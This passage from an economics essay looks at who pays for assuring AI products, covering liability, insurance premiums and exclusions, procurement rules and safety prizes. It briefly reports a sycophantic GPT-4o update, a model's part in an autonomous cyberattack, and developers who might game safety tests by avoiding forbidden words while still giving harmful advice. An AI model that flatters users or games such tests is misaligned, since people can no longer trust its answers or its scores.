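where n is the supplier's safety data, k is the agency's own, and b is the cost of accidents before any extra training. The exponent β measures how quickly data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the supplier's general data is less useful for the agency's particular task. The agency adds data until the total, k + n^ρ, reaches a target, which is

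(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A is the effect of higher costs on the agency's profit, and λ is the price of its data. If β is 1, cutting the agency's accident costs by 99% cuts the target by 90%. If accidents cost the agency nothing, the target is zero, as in Catalini and colleagues' model.

When the agencies do pay for accidents, competition pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals, which helps the agency but not the industry as a whole. With five agencies, a β of 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas put the target about 53% above the level that would maximise total profit. That benchmark leaves out harm to customers that the agencies don't pay for, so exceeding it doesn't mean the agencies are too careful.

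The supplier may invest too little by the same benchmark. Its safety training helps every agency, but it must bargain for a share of the benefit. Suppose it charges fixed subscription fees and captures half the benefit, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the agencies also invest, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. Total safety doesn't fall in this case, because the agencies make up the difference, but each has to pay separately for work the supplier could have done once for everyone. The same could happen with assurance if every hospital had to test a model that its supplier could have tested for all of them.

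Making the supplier liable does not always increase investment in safety. Tsoy finds that if a regulator merely transfers part of the agencies' existing liability to the supplier, fees rise but safety investment and profits stay the same. New liability for losses that customers used to bear usually raises investment, but if training can do little to reduce those losses, lower profits may lead companies to invest less.

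The result about transferring liability depends on companies understanding the risks and being able to pay. If the hospital can't tell how often a model misses cancers, it may not negotiate for a safer one, whereas a liable supplier has its own reason to find out. Tsoy also considers only smaller errors that become predictably less frequent with more training, and excludes catastrophic risks, which could cost far more than any company in the analysis could pay.

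### When the seller cannot pay

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. Suppose the reader's supplier has $2 million in assets, and its next update has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause 50 missed cancers and $10 million of harm. A test that would catch the flaw prevents $1 million of expected harm but saves the owners only $200,000 in expected losses. If the test costs $400,000, the owners do better by skipping it, even if the law makes the supplier liable for all the harm.

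Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, shows how quickly a company's ability to pay can shrink. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and in October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's own *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If valid claims came to a hypothetical $320 million and the sale were the company's only source of money, claimants would recover at most 10 cents on the dollar, and the company would lose nothing more if the harm doubled.

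This is a disadvantage for many narrow suppliers, which tend to be smaller than the companies that sell leading general-purpose models. A hospital might reasonably prefer a large company's indemnity to a small company's, even if the small company's product fails less often. Under the European directive, a company that builds a product from someone else's software may have to pay the patient in full if the software supplier is bankrupt, so it needs to examine the supplier's finances as well as its error rate. If nobody liable can pay, countries may compensate victims through a public or industry scheme, but the directive doesn't require them to.

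Catalini and colleagues expect well-capitalized companies to sell AI's work together with a promise to pay for its failures. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini calls this "liability as a service" and predicts that companies able to understand and underwrite the risks will earn the profits. A start-up might supply the mammogram reader while a larger company guarantees its results. The hospital would still pay an assurance premium, but much of the assurance rent could go to the guarantor.

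## How insurance prices assurance

A company that guarantees an AI product has to put a price on the product's failures, as insurers do. The hospital pays a premium, and the insurer pays the patients' claims. If the insurer charges the hospital less for using a certified product, the saving is part of K in the buyer's rule.

An insured hospital does not bear the losses its policy covers, so its financial reason to choose a safer product is a lower premium. If the insurer charged every hospital the same, that reason would disappear. Insurance can therefore increase the demand for assurance or remove it, depending on how closely premiums follow risk.

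### How large a discount could be

Suppose the hospital is liable for every missed cancer, one in ten affected patients files a claim, and each claim costs $200,000. At 20,000 scans a year, the certified reader misses two cancers it should have caught and the general-purpose model misses four. The insurer expects to pay $40,000 a year if the hospital uses the certified reader and $80,000 if it uses the general-purpose model.

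It then adds a margin in case it has the failure rate wrong. Say this is 10% for the reader, which an outsider has tested, and 50% for the general-purpose model, which nobody has tested on mammograms. The insurer also needs capital in case many hospitals claim in the same year, and it has expenses to cover. (All these figures are invented.)

| Part of the insurance premium | Certified reader | General-purpose model |
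|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Uncertainty about the failure rate | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Capital for correlated losses | $18,000 | $36,000 |
| Cost of writing the policy | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Commission, tax and profit (20% of the total) | $16,500 | $40,000 |
| Total | $82,500 | $200,000 |

Insurance costs $117,500, or 59%, less for the reader than for the general-purpose model. That saves the hospital $5.88 a scan, which more than covers the reader's $4.60 higher price. About a third of the saving, $2.00 a scan, comes from fewer expected claims, and the rest comes from the other charges, which are also lower for the reader. Without insurance, the hospital would save only the $2.00 and would choose the general-purpose model.

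Actual discounts for safety have been smaller. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance, 15–25% for anaesthetists who adopted recommended practices, and up to about 40% for nuclear operators. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so gains if people believe safety earns discounts.

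The hospital needs a 46% discount on its insurance to recover the $92,000 a year that the verified reader adds to its costs. A 25% discount would save only $50,000. But if every affected patient claimed, insuring the general-purpose model would cost nearly $2 million a year, and a 5% discount would be enough. Insurance discounts can therefore persuade buyers to pay for assurance where insurance is expensive compared with the product, as it might be in surgery or aviation.

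An insurer must also be able to tell safer customers from riskier ones. If it couldn't, and half its hospitals used each product, it would have to charge them all about $141,000. The safer hospitals would then start to leave and the price would rise towards $200,000, as in Akerlof's market for lemons.

A business survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance-industry research body, hints at this problem. Firms that use generative AI heavily, or have already had a serious AI incident, tend to be more interested in AI insurance. A certificate could help an insurer sort its customers by risk.

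### Exclusions and silence

Most insurers don't yet price AI in this way. RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of insurers' regulatory filings in September 2026. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, some insurers exclude AI losses and some explicitly cover them, but the largest group does neither. Trout and colleagues estimate that these "silent" policies held more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

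An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI gives a buyer, such as a hospital, little reason to pay for assurance. An insurer that never asked whether the hospital uses AI can't offer a discount for using a certified product, and a hospital that thinks it is covered may ignore potential losses from AI. RAND concludes that policies silent on AI make disputes more likely, so the hospital may learn that it isn't covered only when it makes a claim.

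American insurers are starting to replace silence with exclusions. The data company Verisk owns the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

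- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these forms. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but how widely they are used may not be clear until policies come up for renewal. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for specialist policies, which applies to any use of AI and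 even to a company's public statements about its AI.

These exclusions depend on the type of technology, not on how well anyone has tested it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. The general-purpose model clearly fits that definition. A narrow model that only marks suspicious areas on a scan may not, although an insurer could argue that a mark is a response. A narrow supplier might therefore gain an advantage unrelated to its test evidence. The hospital would usually claim on its malpractice policy for a missed cancer, so exclusions in professional policies matter more to it than these do.

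An exclusion should make assurance more valuable because the buyer bears the loss itself. In the example, a hospital with an exclusion would save $2.00 a scan in expected claims by using the reader, compared with $5.88 if an insurer priced the risk fully. That saving is too small to make the hospital buy the reader unless it is very worried about a large claim.

Buyers may also not know about the exclusions. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits from concern about gaps in cover.

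Interested parties also disagree about how much AI is costing insurers. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" while arguing against broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that AI losses are mounting on insurers' balance sheets. Brokers want broad policies to offer their clients, while AIUC, where Trout works, can sell more if ordinary policies look inadequate. If Doyle is right, insurers have few claims on which to base a discount.

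Some British insurers have moved towards explicitly covering AI in their main commercial policies, while American insurers concentrate on excluding it, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Explicit cover is more promising for suppliers of narrow AI, because an insurer that has agreed to pay for AI failures has a reason to ask how often they happen.

### Specialist cover

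A few specialists design insurance policies specifically for AI failures. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions, mainly using insurers' public materials. They have no financial interest in the insurers they discuss. The table shows four of these specialists.

| Seller | What it checks | What it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
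| AIUC | Audit against its own standard, AIUC-1 | AI agents' false answers, copyright infringement and data leaks | $50 million |
| Armilla | Known AI threats, when pricing its separate product warranty | Model errors and failures of AI agents | $25 million |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Performance against a guaranteed level, with regular reports | The cost of falling short of the guarantee | Set for each guarantee |
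| Testudo | None listed | AI liability for mid-sized businesses | None listed |

Leung and colleagues list no prices or discounts for any of these policies, so their study can't show how much a good test result saves a customer. None of the explicit AI products they examined has a published claims history either. They recorded what sellers advertise, and they warn that a policy's wording may cover less.

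Munich Re's product, which dates from 2018, is the closest to the warranties discussed earlier. An AI supplier promises its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs the promise. The insurer charges by volume, limits its exposure on each guarantee, and receives regular reports that could reveal a problem early. This suits a narrow product because the supplier can measure whether it meets the guarantee. The customs supplier could promise an error rate below 0.1% and insure itself against the cost of missing it, whereas a promise of "good answers" would be much harder to insure.

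AIUC relies more on audits. Its founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, describe the scheme in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host has invested in the company. The AIUC-1 standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society. Auditors review a system's safeguards and then attack the system to test them. Insurers use the results in place of the claims history they lack, and Dattani says that failing to meet the standard would affect a customer's premium much as reckless driving affects the price of car insurance.

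An AIUC-1 audit is therefore much broader than a test of how often a reader misses tumours, and it is meant for AI agents, most of which run on general-purpose models. The podcast names the coding company Cognition and the customer-service companies Ada and Intercom among AIUC's supporters. If insurers reward these audits, demand for assurance will rise, but much of that demand may go to better-tested products built on general-purpose models.

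AIUC, Armilla and Testudo are managing general agents, which means they arrange policies while other insurers put up most or all of the money. An agent that earns commission on each sale has a reason to approve doubtful customers, much as a laboratory has a reason to pass doubtful products when the vendor pays for its tests. An agent that shared in the losses would have a reason to be strict. AIUC's founders say they plan to structure their incentives to avoid a race to the bottom like the one among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

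Buyers should also ask who pays claims if the insurer fails. RAND found no stand-alone AI policies filed in America's "admitted" market, where states license insurers. Leung and colleagues note that several of the products they studied are sold outside that market, which affects a buyer's protection in an insolvency.

### When many customers share one model

The hospital's insurance premium includes a charge for capital because other hospitals might claim in the same year. Suppose the insurer covers 100 hospitals that all use the general-purpose model, so it expects 40 claims a year. If the claims were independent, there would almost never be more than 60, so $4 million of extra capital would be enough. If capital costs the insurer 5% a year, holding it adds $2,000 to each hospital's premium.

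But one faulty update could make the model worse at every hospital at the same time. If the insurer has to survive a year with ten times the usual number of claims, it needs $72 million of extra capital, which adds $36,000 to each premium. The expected number of claims hasn't changed, but the insurer can no longer rely on good results at one hospital to offset bad results at another.

Trout and colleagues say that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments. They give the example of a 2025 update meant to make OpenAI's GPT-4o more agreeable, which OpenAI withdrew a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. Gallagher, an insurance broker, also warns that reliance on a few model providers makes widespread losses under silent policies more likely. Leung and colleagues conclude that covering the worst correlated loss would cost more than customers would plausibly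 pay, and found no public product covering such losses across many insured companies.

If the 100 hospitals were split equally among three models and only one failed, the charge would fall from $36,000 to $12,000. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers already keep a backup from another provider. But backups work best when a model stops responding. If a model starts missing more tumours instead, there may be no sign that anyone should switch. The hospital's certificate also may not cover the backup.

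A narrow product has this problem too if it is built on one of the same general-purpose models. One update to a shared model can cause both a mammogram reader and a contract-checking tool to fail. The mammogram reader's supplier can keep using a fixed version and test any new one before adopting it, but the model's owner may eventually withdraw the old version. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by model providers while those losses remain uninsurable. The supplier could then lose cover for the failures it is least able to prevent.

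A reader with its own neural network avoids the model provider's mistakes, but all the hospitals that use it still depend on the same product, so the first table includes an $18,000 capital charge for it. An insurer can limit this exposure by insuring fewer of those hospitals. Exposure to a general-purpose model is harder to limit because it is spread across hospitals, law firms and shops, often through policies that don't mention AI. Even narrow products with separate networks may share a cloud provider, and a single court ruling could create liability for many of them at once.

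### The precedent of cyber insurance

Some people expect insurers to become private regulators of AI. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a certification system under which insurers would refuse to cover uncertified AI, making it "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable." AIUC's founders make a milder version of the argument, citing fire insurers that wrote building codes and paid for safety tests of electrical products.

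Cyber insurance is a more recent test. Insurers gave discounts of up to 25% for good security. They also eventually agreed on minimum controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. But Trout and colleagues argue that insurers had little power to insist on these controls earlier because they were competing for customers. A surge in ransomware then caused an abrupt swing in insurance prices in 2020 and 2021. Trout and colleagues think earlier minimum requirements might have reduced the damage. That conclusion supports the common standards AIUC wants, but it is also consistent with the order of events.

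Competition can weaken the case for assurance even when nobody drops a safety requirement. In the hospital example, if a price war cut both insurance premiums by 25%, the reader's discount would still be 59%, but it would be worth $88,125 instead of $117,500. That is less than the $92,000 a year the reader adds to the hospital's costs, so the hospital would switch to the general-purpose model.

Cyber insurers also pay for only a small part of the harm, which limits their influence. Trout and colleagues report that when a company has cyber insurance, the policy covers 28% of losses in the average breach. Across the economy, they estimate that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses.

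Insurers have had more success elsewhere. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists began pooling claims data to find out what was going wrong. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Other medical advances probably contributed. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators combined peer inspections with insurance from an industry mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. An operator that disliked the mutual's requirements presumably had few other insurers to choose from, unlike a company buying cyber cover.

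AI insurers can't simply copy the controls that worked in cyber insurance. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Accuracy tests would also miss many current disputes. Of 249 generative AI lawsuits RAND examined, 150 concerned alleged intellectual-property violations or improper training by developers, rather than what the models did in use. A low rate of missed tumours would not protect the supplier of a scan-reading model from a claim that it had trained the model on scans without permission.

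Insurers can refuse to cover an uncertified product, but that makes it commercially unusable only if customers need the cover. A large hospital might decide to pay its own claims. A small one might go without cover and risk a lawsuit, unless the law, a lender or one of its own customers requires it to be insured.

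## When rules require assurance

Governments and large customers can also demand assurance directly. An entry requirement bars uncertified products from a market or contract, so a supplier gains nothing by exceeding the pass mark. Under a scoring rule, the buyer weighs each bid's measured performance against its price, so a better product can win at a higher price.

Suppose a public hospital invites bids to read its mammograms. In every 10,000 scans, a basic reader misses three cancers that it should have caught, and a better reader misses one. The basic reader costs $3.00 a scan and the better one $5.00. A general-purpose model costs 40 cents, but nobody has tested it on mammograms. (These figures are invented.)

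If the hospital looks only at price, it buys the general-purpose model. If it admits only products that an outside tester has found to miss three cancers or fewer, it excludes the general-purpose model and buys the basic reader. The basic reader's supplier could then raise its price to just under $5.00, because its only qualified rival charges that much. The better reader's supplier might respond by making a cheaper, worse product.

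Now suppose the hospital keeps the entry requirement but, when it compares bids, adds $2 a scan for each miss per 10,000. The basic reader's adjusted bid is $9.00 and the better reader's is $7.00, so the better reader wins and its supplier receives $5.00 a scan. The better reader would win with any charge above $1 per miss.

The general-purpose supplier could also pay for a test. Suppose the test raises the supplier's price to $1.00 and shows that its model misses two cancers per 10,000 scans. The table gives each product's score, and the lowest score wins.

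| Scoring rule, after the entry requirement | Basic reader | Better reader | Tested general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | $3.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Price plus $2 per miss | $9.00 | $7.00 | $5.00 |
| Price plus $20 per miss | $63.00 | $25.00 | $41.00 |

The better reader now wins only if the charge per miss is above $4. If each missed cancer does $200,000 of harm, as in the liability example, the charge that matches the harm is $20. An entry requirement therefore protects narrow suppliers only until a general-purpose supplier passes the same test. A scoring rule can protect them for longer, but only if their products fail less often and the buyer sets a high enough charge for failure.

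### The Common Criteria

American rules for buying security products show how an entry requirement can change. The Common Criteria originally graded evaluations from level 1 to level 7. A higher level meant a more thorough examination, though not necessarily a more secure product. In January 2000, a government committee issued NSTISSP 11, a policy on commercial security products for national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks. From July 2002, agencies could buy these products only if they had passed an approved evaluation, usually under the Common Criteria.

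The policy created demand for certificates, but agencies couldn't always find a certified product that did what they needed. They couldn't get blanket waivers, so they had to ask permission to defer compliance case by case. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that matching agencies' needs to evaluated products was one of the scheme's main difficulties. Vendors complained about the cost and about delays so long that a new version of a product could be on sale before the old one was certified.

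Graded levels gave vendors some reason to exceed the minimum, because buyers could compare levels and some defence customers asked for a particular one. Many well-known products stopped at level 4, the highest level at which member countries generally accepted one another's certificates. Windows 2000 reached it in 2002. Green Hills had a kernel certified at level 6 in 2008, but few commercial vendors followed.

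From 2009, the American scheme replaced the levels with protection profiles, each a standard list of security requirements and tests for one type of product, such as a firewall. In 2013, a policy called CNSSP 11 made these profiles the basis for purchases. The following year, member countries stopped recognising one another's certificates above level 2 unless the evaluation followed a jointly developed profile.

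Profiles made certificates easier to compare, because every firewall now goes through the same tests. They also removed the reward for exceeding the minimum. The American scheme requires "exact conformance", which means a vendor can't add its own security claims to the evaluation. A firewall maker that has proved its code correct gets the same certificate as one that has only passed the tests, so it has to find another way to convince buyers that its product is worth more.

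Profiles do suit narrow products in one respect, since they assume that a product has a known job.

### How the US government buys AI

The White House budget office (OMB) sets rules for most federal purchases of AI outside national security in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The rules cover contracts that agencies have put out to bid since the end of September 2025. As far as practicable, agencies must test products before choosing one. Their contracts must also let them keep testing afterwards, using data that resembles real use and that the vendor can't see.

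These tests should help suppliers of narrow AI, because a general assistant needs a separate test for each job. OMB also encourages agencies to link payment to performance, which could reward suppliers for exceeding the minimum. But the link is optional, and agencies must first consider whether the performance measure reflects what they want.

The memorandum gives no general preference to narrow products, and one of its exemptions puts them at a disadvantage. Common commercial software with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, is exempt if it is widely available and has substantial uses besides AI. Specialised products and those customised for an agency remain covered.

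An agency official must also grant an AI system an authorisation to operate before the agency can use it. For cloud services, this usually involves FedRAMP, a federal programme that produces security assessments agencies can reuse. The assessment doesn't measure how often a model gives wrong answers, or establish that it will behave well. In August 2026, agencies gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through a FedRAMP-authorised version of ChatGPT. One of the models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack only weeks earlier, as Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*.

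FedRAMP has favoured general assistants. In August 2025, it began giving priority to conversational AI for "routine and repeated use by federal workers" (FedRAMP, 2025). To qualify, a service had to be in demand within the government and able to meet the requirements of a faster process, called 20x, within two months, according to the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies (GSA, 2025). In November 2026, the AI search company Perplexity became the first to complete the full 20x process at roughly the old "moderate" security level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*).

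Even without priority, general assistants find authorisation easier to afford, because their suppliers can spread its cost over far more users.

The government has also bought general-purpose models at nominal prices. In August 2025, GSA agreed to prices of $1 per agency for ChatGPT and 47 cents for Google's Gemini. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026) puts the price of Claude at $1 per agency, but Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) puts it at $1 per user.

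Two of these offers have since given way to discounts on usage:

| Model | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Half price for usage until the end of 2028, with no minimum spend |
| Claude | 40% off usage, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | The 47-cent deal, extended to 28 February 2027 |

*OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports the ChatGPT terms, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports the Gemini extension. GSA says its AI deals saved $1.4 billion across about 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. Token Runner points out that GSA calculated the savings against list prices and that nobody has audited them.

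These prices should make little difference to a buyer that counts the cost of failures, as the importer's case showed. The deals probably matter more because they give employees an approved assistant, whereas buying a narrow tool requires a budget and a tender. Under the new terms, agencies again pay for each extra task, and Wilkinson cites analysts who warn that they will struggle to predict their bills. A narrow supplier could advertise a fixed price per scan, although that has nothing to do with assurance.

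GSA has also written a contract clause for AI, which took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) describes it in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suppliers of large language models must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the models answer factual questions accurately and indicate when an answer is uncertain. Suppliers must also report within seven days any change that materially worsens a model's performance, bias or safeguards. The government may test a model for truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time.

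The June draft applied only where a language model would process government data (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The final clause's requirements to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty also concern language models. They probably wouldn't apply to a mammogram-reading system with its own image-recognition network. That would save the supplier some paperwork but give an agency no reason to pay more for the system.

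### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for AI in high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, the first of which had been due to start that August. The table shows the amended dates.

| Who has the duties | Main duties | Who checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight, achieve appropriate accuracy | Mostly the supplier itself | 2 December 2027 |
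| Suppliers of AI in regulated products that need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The same | An outside assessor | 2 August 2028 |
| Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training data | The European Commission | 2 August 2025 |
| Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Also test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents, secure the model | The European Commission | 2 August 2025 |

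The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Many of these entry requirements don't produce assurance in the sense used here. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can usually assess its own compliance, so a buyer may never see evidence of an outside check. The mammogram reader would need an outside assessment because it is a medical device. The importer's customs software isn't on the high-risk list.

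In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that the Act unfairly restricts some specialised models more than general ones. They attribute this to lobbying by companies with large models, and compare the result to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on a patient's eye.

A small company selling a hiring tool will have to manage its risks and document its accuracy for that task, while the developer of a general-purpose model has no such duty for each of the thousands of tasks its customers might try. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why the rules differ in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The uses of a general-purpose model vary so much that rules for the model itself tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A task-specific system has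 a clear objective and a known range of inputs, so regulators can ask for evaluations that others can repeat.

But the high-risk duties depend on what a system is used for, not on how narrow it is. The same duties apply to a hiring tool whether it is built on a general-purpose model or has its own small network. If a company uses a general assistant for a high-risk purpose that its supplier never intended, the company can legally become the supplier and take on the supplier's duties. A buyer who chooses a compliant narrow product avoids that cost, and the saving belongs in K.

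In December 2026 the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply but its high-risk duties don't, so for now developers of general-purpose models have the heavier burden. Even after 2027, most narrow products will have few duties under the Act because they don't serve a high-risk use.

Under the Act, a system for a listed use can avoid the high-risk category if it performs only "a narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents, and doesn't profile people. The supplier then saves the cost of compliance but has less evidence to show its customers.

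### A preference for narrow tools in policing

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of British policing, Relins and Birks (2026) recommend choosing narrow AI wherever it will do the job. They argue that developers of a narrow tool have to define the task, inspect the data and measure the errors, which is much of the work that safety requires. A police force can prompt a general-purpose model and start using its answers without doing any of this.

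They think human review doesn't solve the problem. An officer can weigh a face-matching score against other facts about the case. But if a model summarises a long file, the officer has to read the file to find out what the summary omitted, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

Relins and Birks propose requiring police forces to consider whether a narrow tool is viable before adopting a general-purpose system, and to record why if it isn't. They concede that "in many cases, the answer will be no", because the force may lack training data, the task may be too new or development may cost too much. They also want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is enough evidence about particular policing tasks, though they don't reject the technology outright.

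The paper argues for preferring narrow tools but doesn't test whether forces that do so make fewer mistakes. Its authors acknowledge that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice. They would also treat any system that contains a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow its task, which seems too strict for some uses. If a model only has to assign each crime report to one of 20 categories, a tester can count its errors as easily as a narrow tool's. The recommendation is more convincing for open-ended work such as summaries, but that is also where a force is least likely to find a narrow alternative.

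A force that followed the recommendation would give narrow suppliers an advantage over general-purpose ones, but not over one another. If three companies offered suitable face-matching tools, the force could still buy the cheapest.

### Paying for more than the minimum

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for regulators to reward developers that exceed the minimum standard. A regulator sets a minimum compliance score and rejects models that fall short. It pairs the remaining models at random and gives the developer of the higher-scoring model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Both models can go on sale. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the loser doesn't get back what it spent on compliance.

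With only a minimum score, a developer spends just enough to pass. A simplified version of the auction shows how the premium changes this. Suppose every developer would pay to reach the minimum anyway, and each privately values the premium at somewhere between zero and P, with all values equally likely. A developer that values it at v has a v/P chance of facing a rival that values it less. It therefore keeps spending until one more dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings, which gives extra spending of

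v²/(2P)

If P is $1 million, a developer that values the premium at $400,000 spends an extra $80,000, and one that values it at the full $1 million spends an extra $500,000. On average, developers spend about $167,000 extra, compared with zero under an entry requirement alone.

In experiments by Bornstein and colleagues, the auction raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a simple minimum standard. Bornstein and colleagues assume that one score can sum up compliance, that the regulator and developers test on the same kind of data, and that higher scores always cost more. A regulator could meet the first two conditions for AI mammogram readers, but would struggle to rank a mammogram reader against a chatbot. The University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sends AI Safety to Market* acknowledges that the scheme would also need a regulatory body and agreed ways to measure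 safety, neither of which is in place.

The model also assumes that a given score costs every developer the same. If a narrow supplier could reach a high score on its task more cheaply, it would win the premium more often than a general-purpose rival. The regulator would still have to be careful about leaving out either kind of developer. Bornstein and colleagues cite a model by Laufer and colleagues in which a specialist and a general-purpose developer both affect safety. Regulating both can make AI safer, but regulating only one can backfire.

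*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a paper by economists at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, proposes prizes instead. The EU would announce a series of safety milestones, such as a given level of factual accuracy, and pay a fixed reward to the first developer to reach each one. Developers who missed one reward could compete for the next. The EU would pay only for results, so developers would bear the cost of failed attempts.

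The EU would have to guess how large a reward developers need, and developers have a reason to exaggerate. Rehse and colleagues suggest asking a sample of developers the smallest reward they would accept and the most they would pay for AI chips. The organisers would then offer each developer chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. Developers with expensive plans probably value chips more, so a developer that exaggerated its costs would tend to face a higher price. The method could fail if developers colluded or didn't understand it.

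Developers could also try to reach a milestone without making a safer model. If the test looked for forbidden words, they could train the model to avoid those words and still give harmful advice. A model that refused every request would be safe but useless. The proposal therefore combines attacks by independent testers with measures of general performance, such as public contests in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

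A mammogram reader couldn't win such a contest, since it can't answer most of the public's questions. The prizes would go to developers of general-purpose models, and the EU might require them to publish their methods for everyone to use. That would be good for safety, but narrow suppliers could lose customers, as they did in the customs example when the general-purpose model's failure rate halved.

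## What happened in markets for safety-certified software

Companies have sold certified operating systems for decades while free ones were available, so sales of the certified systems offer some evidence of whether buyers will pay for assurance. An operating system shares a machine's processor and memory among its programs. In an infusion pump or a car's braking system, it must also ensure that urgent tasks finish on time.

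### FreeRTOS and SAFERTOS

FreeRTOS is a free operating system for small devices, and SAFERTOS is a paid, certified product that does much the same job. They are unusually similar because WHIS, the company that sells SAFERTOS, developed it from FreeRTOS's functional model, which describes what the system does and how other programs use it. Richard Barry created FreeRTOS while working at WHIS.

WHIS engineers did a hazard study of the model to find how each part could fail. They wrote safety requirements to address the weaknesses they found, then designed new code to meet them. According to WHIS, FreeRTOS is designed for speed and small size and lacks many of the checks found necessary in the study. Buyers of SAFERTOS therefore pay for different code as well as evidence.

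The testing company TÜV SÜD has certified SAFERTOS to level 3 of IEC 61508, the industrial standard, and level D of ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard. WHIS's *What to Know Before Choosing a Safety RTOS* (2026) lists what comes with it:

- the source code and a set of tests that the buyer can run;
- a "Design Assurance Pack" of development records, safety analyses and test evidence, which the buyer can use when certifying its own device;
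- user and safety manuals;
- 12 months of support and maintenance.

WHIS builds and verifies each version for one processor and one compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine instructions), and a standard licence covers only that combination. The licence is perpetual and royalty-free, so a manufacturer pays the same fee whether it sells a hundred devices or a million.

Many customers build prototypes with FreeRTOS and move to SAFERTOS when formal development starts. WHIS warns that the two aren't drop-in replacements, so customers have to change some of their own code. They use the free product while a crash only wastes an engineer's afternoon, and pay for assurance once they are designing something that could injure a patient.

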